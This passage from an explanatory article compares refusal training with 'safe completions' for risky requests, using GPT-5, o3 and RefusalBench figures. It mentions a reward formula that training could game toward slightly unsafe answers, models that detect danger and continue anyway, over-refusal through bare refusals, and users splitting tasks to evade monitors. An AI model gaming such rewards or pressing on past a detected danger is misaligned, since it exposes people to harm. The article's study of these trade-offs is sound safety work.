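Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.6. Explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer also raise the helpfulness score.

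OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare the two kinds of training. In a controlled experiment that varied only the safety training, safe completions improved safety on *dual-use* prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. GPT-5's reasoning model, which had safe-completion training, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so these gains may not be due to the safety training alone.

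The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts and mostly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The main benefit in that test was therefore more help at about the same level of risk.

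Leading laboratories don't all handle risky requests this way. OpenAI built safe completions into GPT-5. On the highest-risk prompts in the biology benchmark *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus models always refused outright, while several other companies' models often gave partial answers. But a partial answer isn't necessarily a deliberate safe completion. Of 540 partial answers from models that seldom refused outright, only 32% showed a safety-related reason for holding back. *ALTSTEER* (2026) combines the two approaches by keeping a model's existing refusal boundary and steering its refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. This makes refusals more useful but doesn't address dangerous requests that the model fails to refuse.

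The most important objection to safe completions is that leaving out the steps doesn't reliably make an answer safe, as the general answers in Uppaal and colleagues' tests showed. The models were also less consistently safe when asked for explanations and troubleshooting than when asked for plans and procedures. A rule based mainly on whether an answer contains step-by-step instructions would miss many of those failures, since an explanation of why something fails can be as useful as instructions. Switching to a safer task worked much better, so training should probably reward that more than answering the original request vaguely.

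The reward formula has a related weakness. A borderline answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ earns 0.6, more than a completely safe alternative with $h = 0.5$. Training could favour answers that are slightly unsafe and very helpful, unless the safety grader is strict about borderline cases. Those cases are also the hardest to grade. Uppaal and colleagues found that their automated grader's harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the average human rating by 0.78 for responses to ambiguous requests, but by only about 0.2 for responses to benign or malicious ones.

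Judging answers doesn't remove the threshold either. Graders assess complete answers during training, but in use the model has to decide what to leave out as it writes. It can still fail to detect a danger, or detect it and continue, as GPT-5.4 often did in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. But a dangerous answer usually contains the harmful content openly even when the request only hints at it, which gives the model or a separate monitor a stronger signal. This advantage disappears when a user divides a task so finely that each answer is harmless too.
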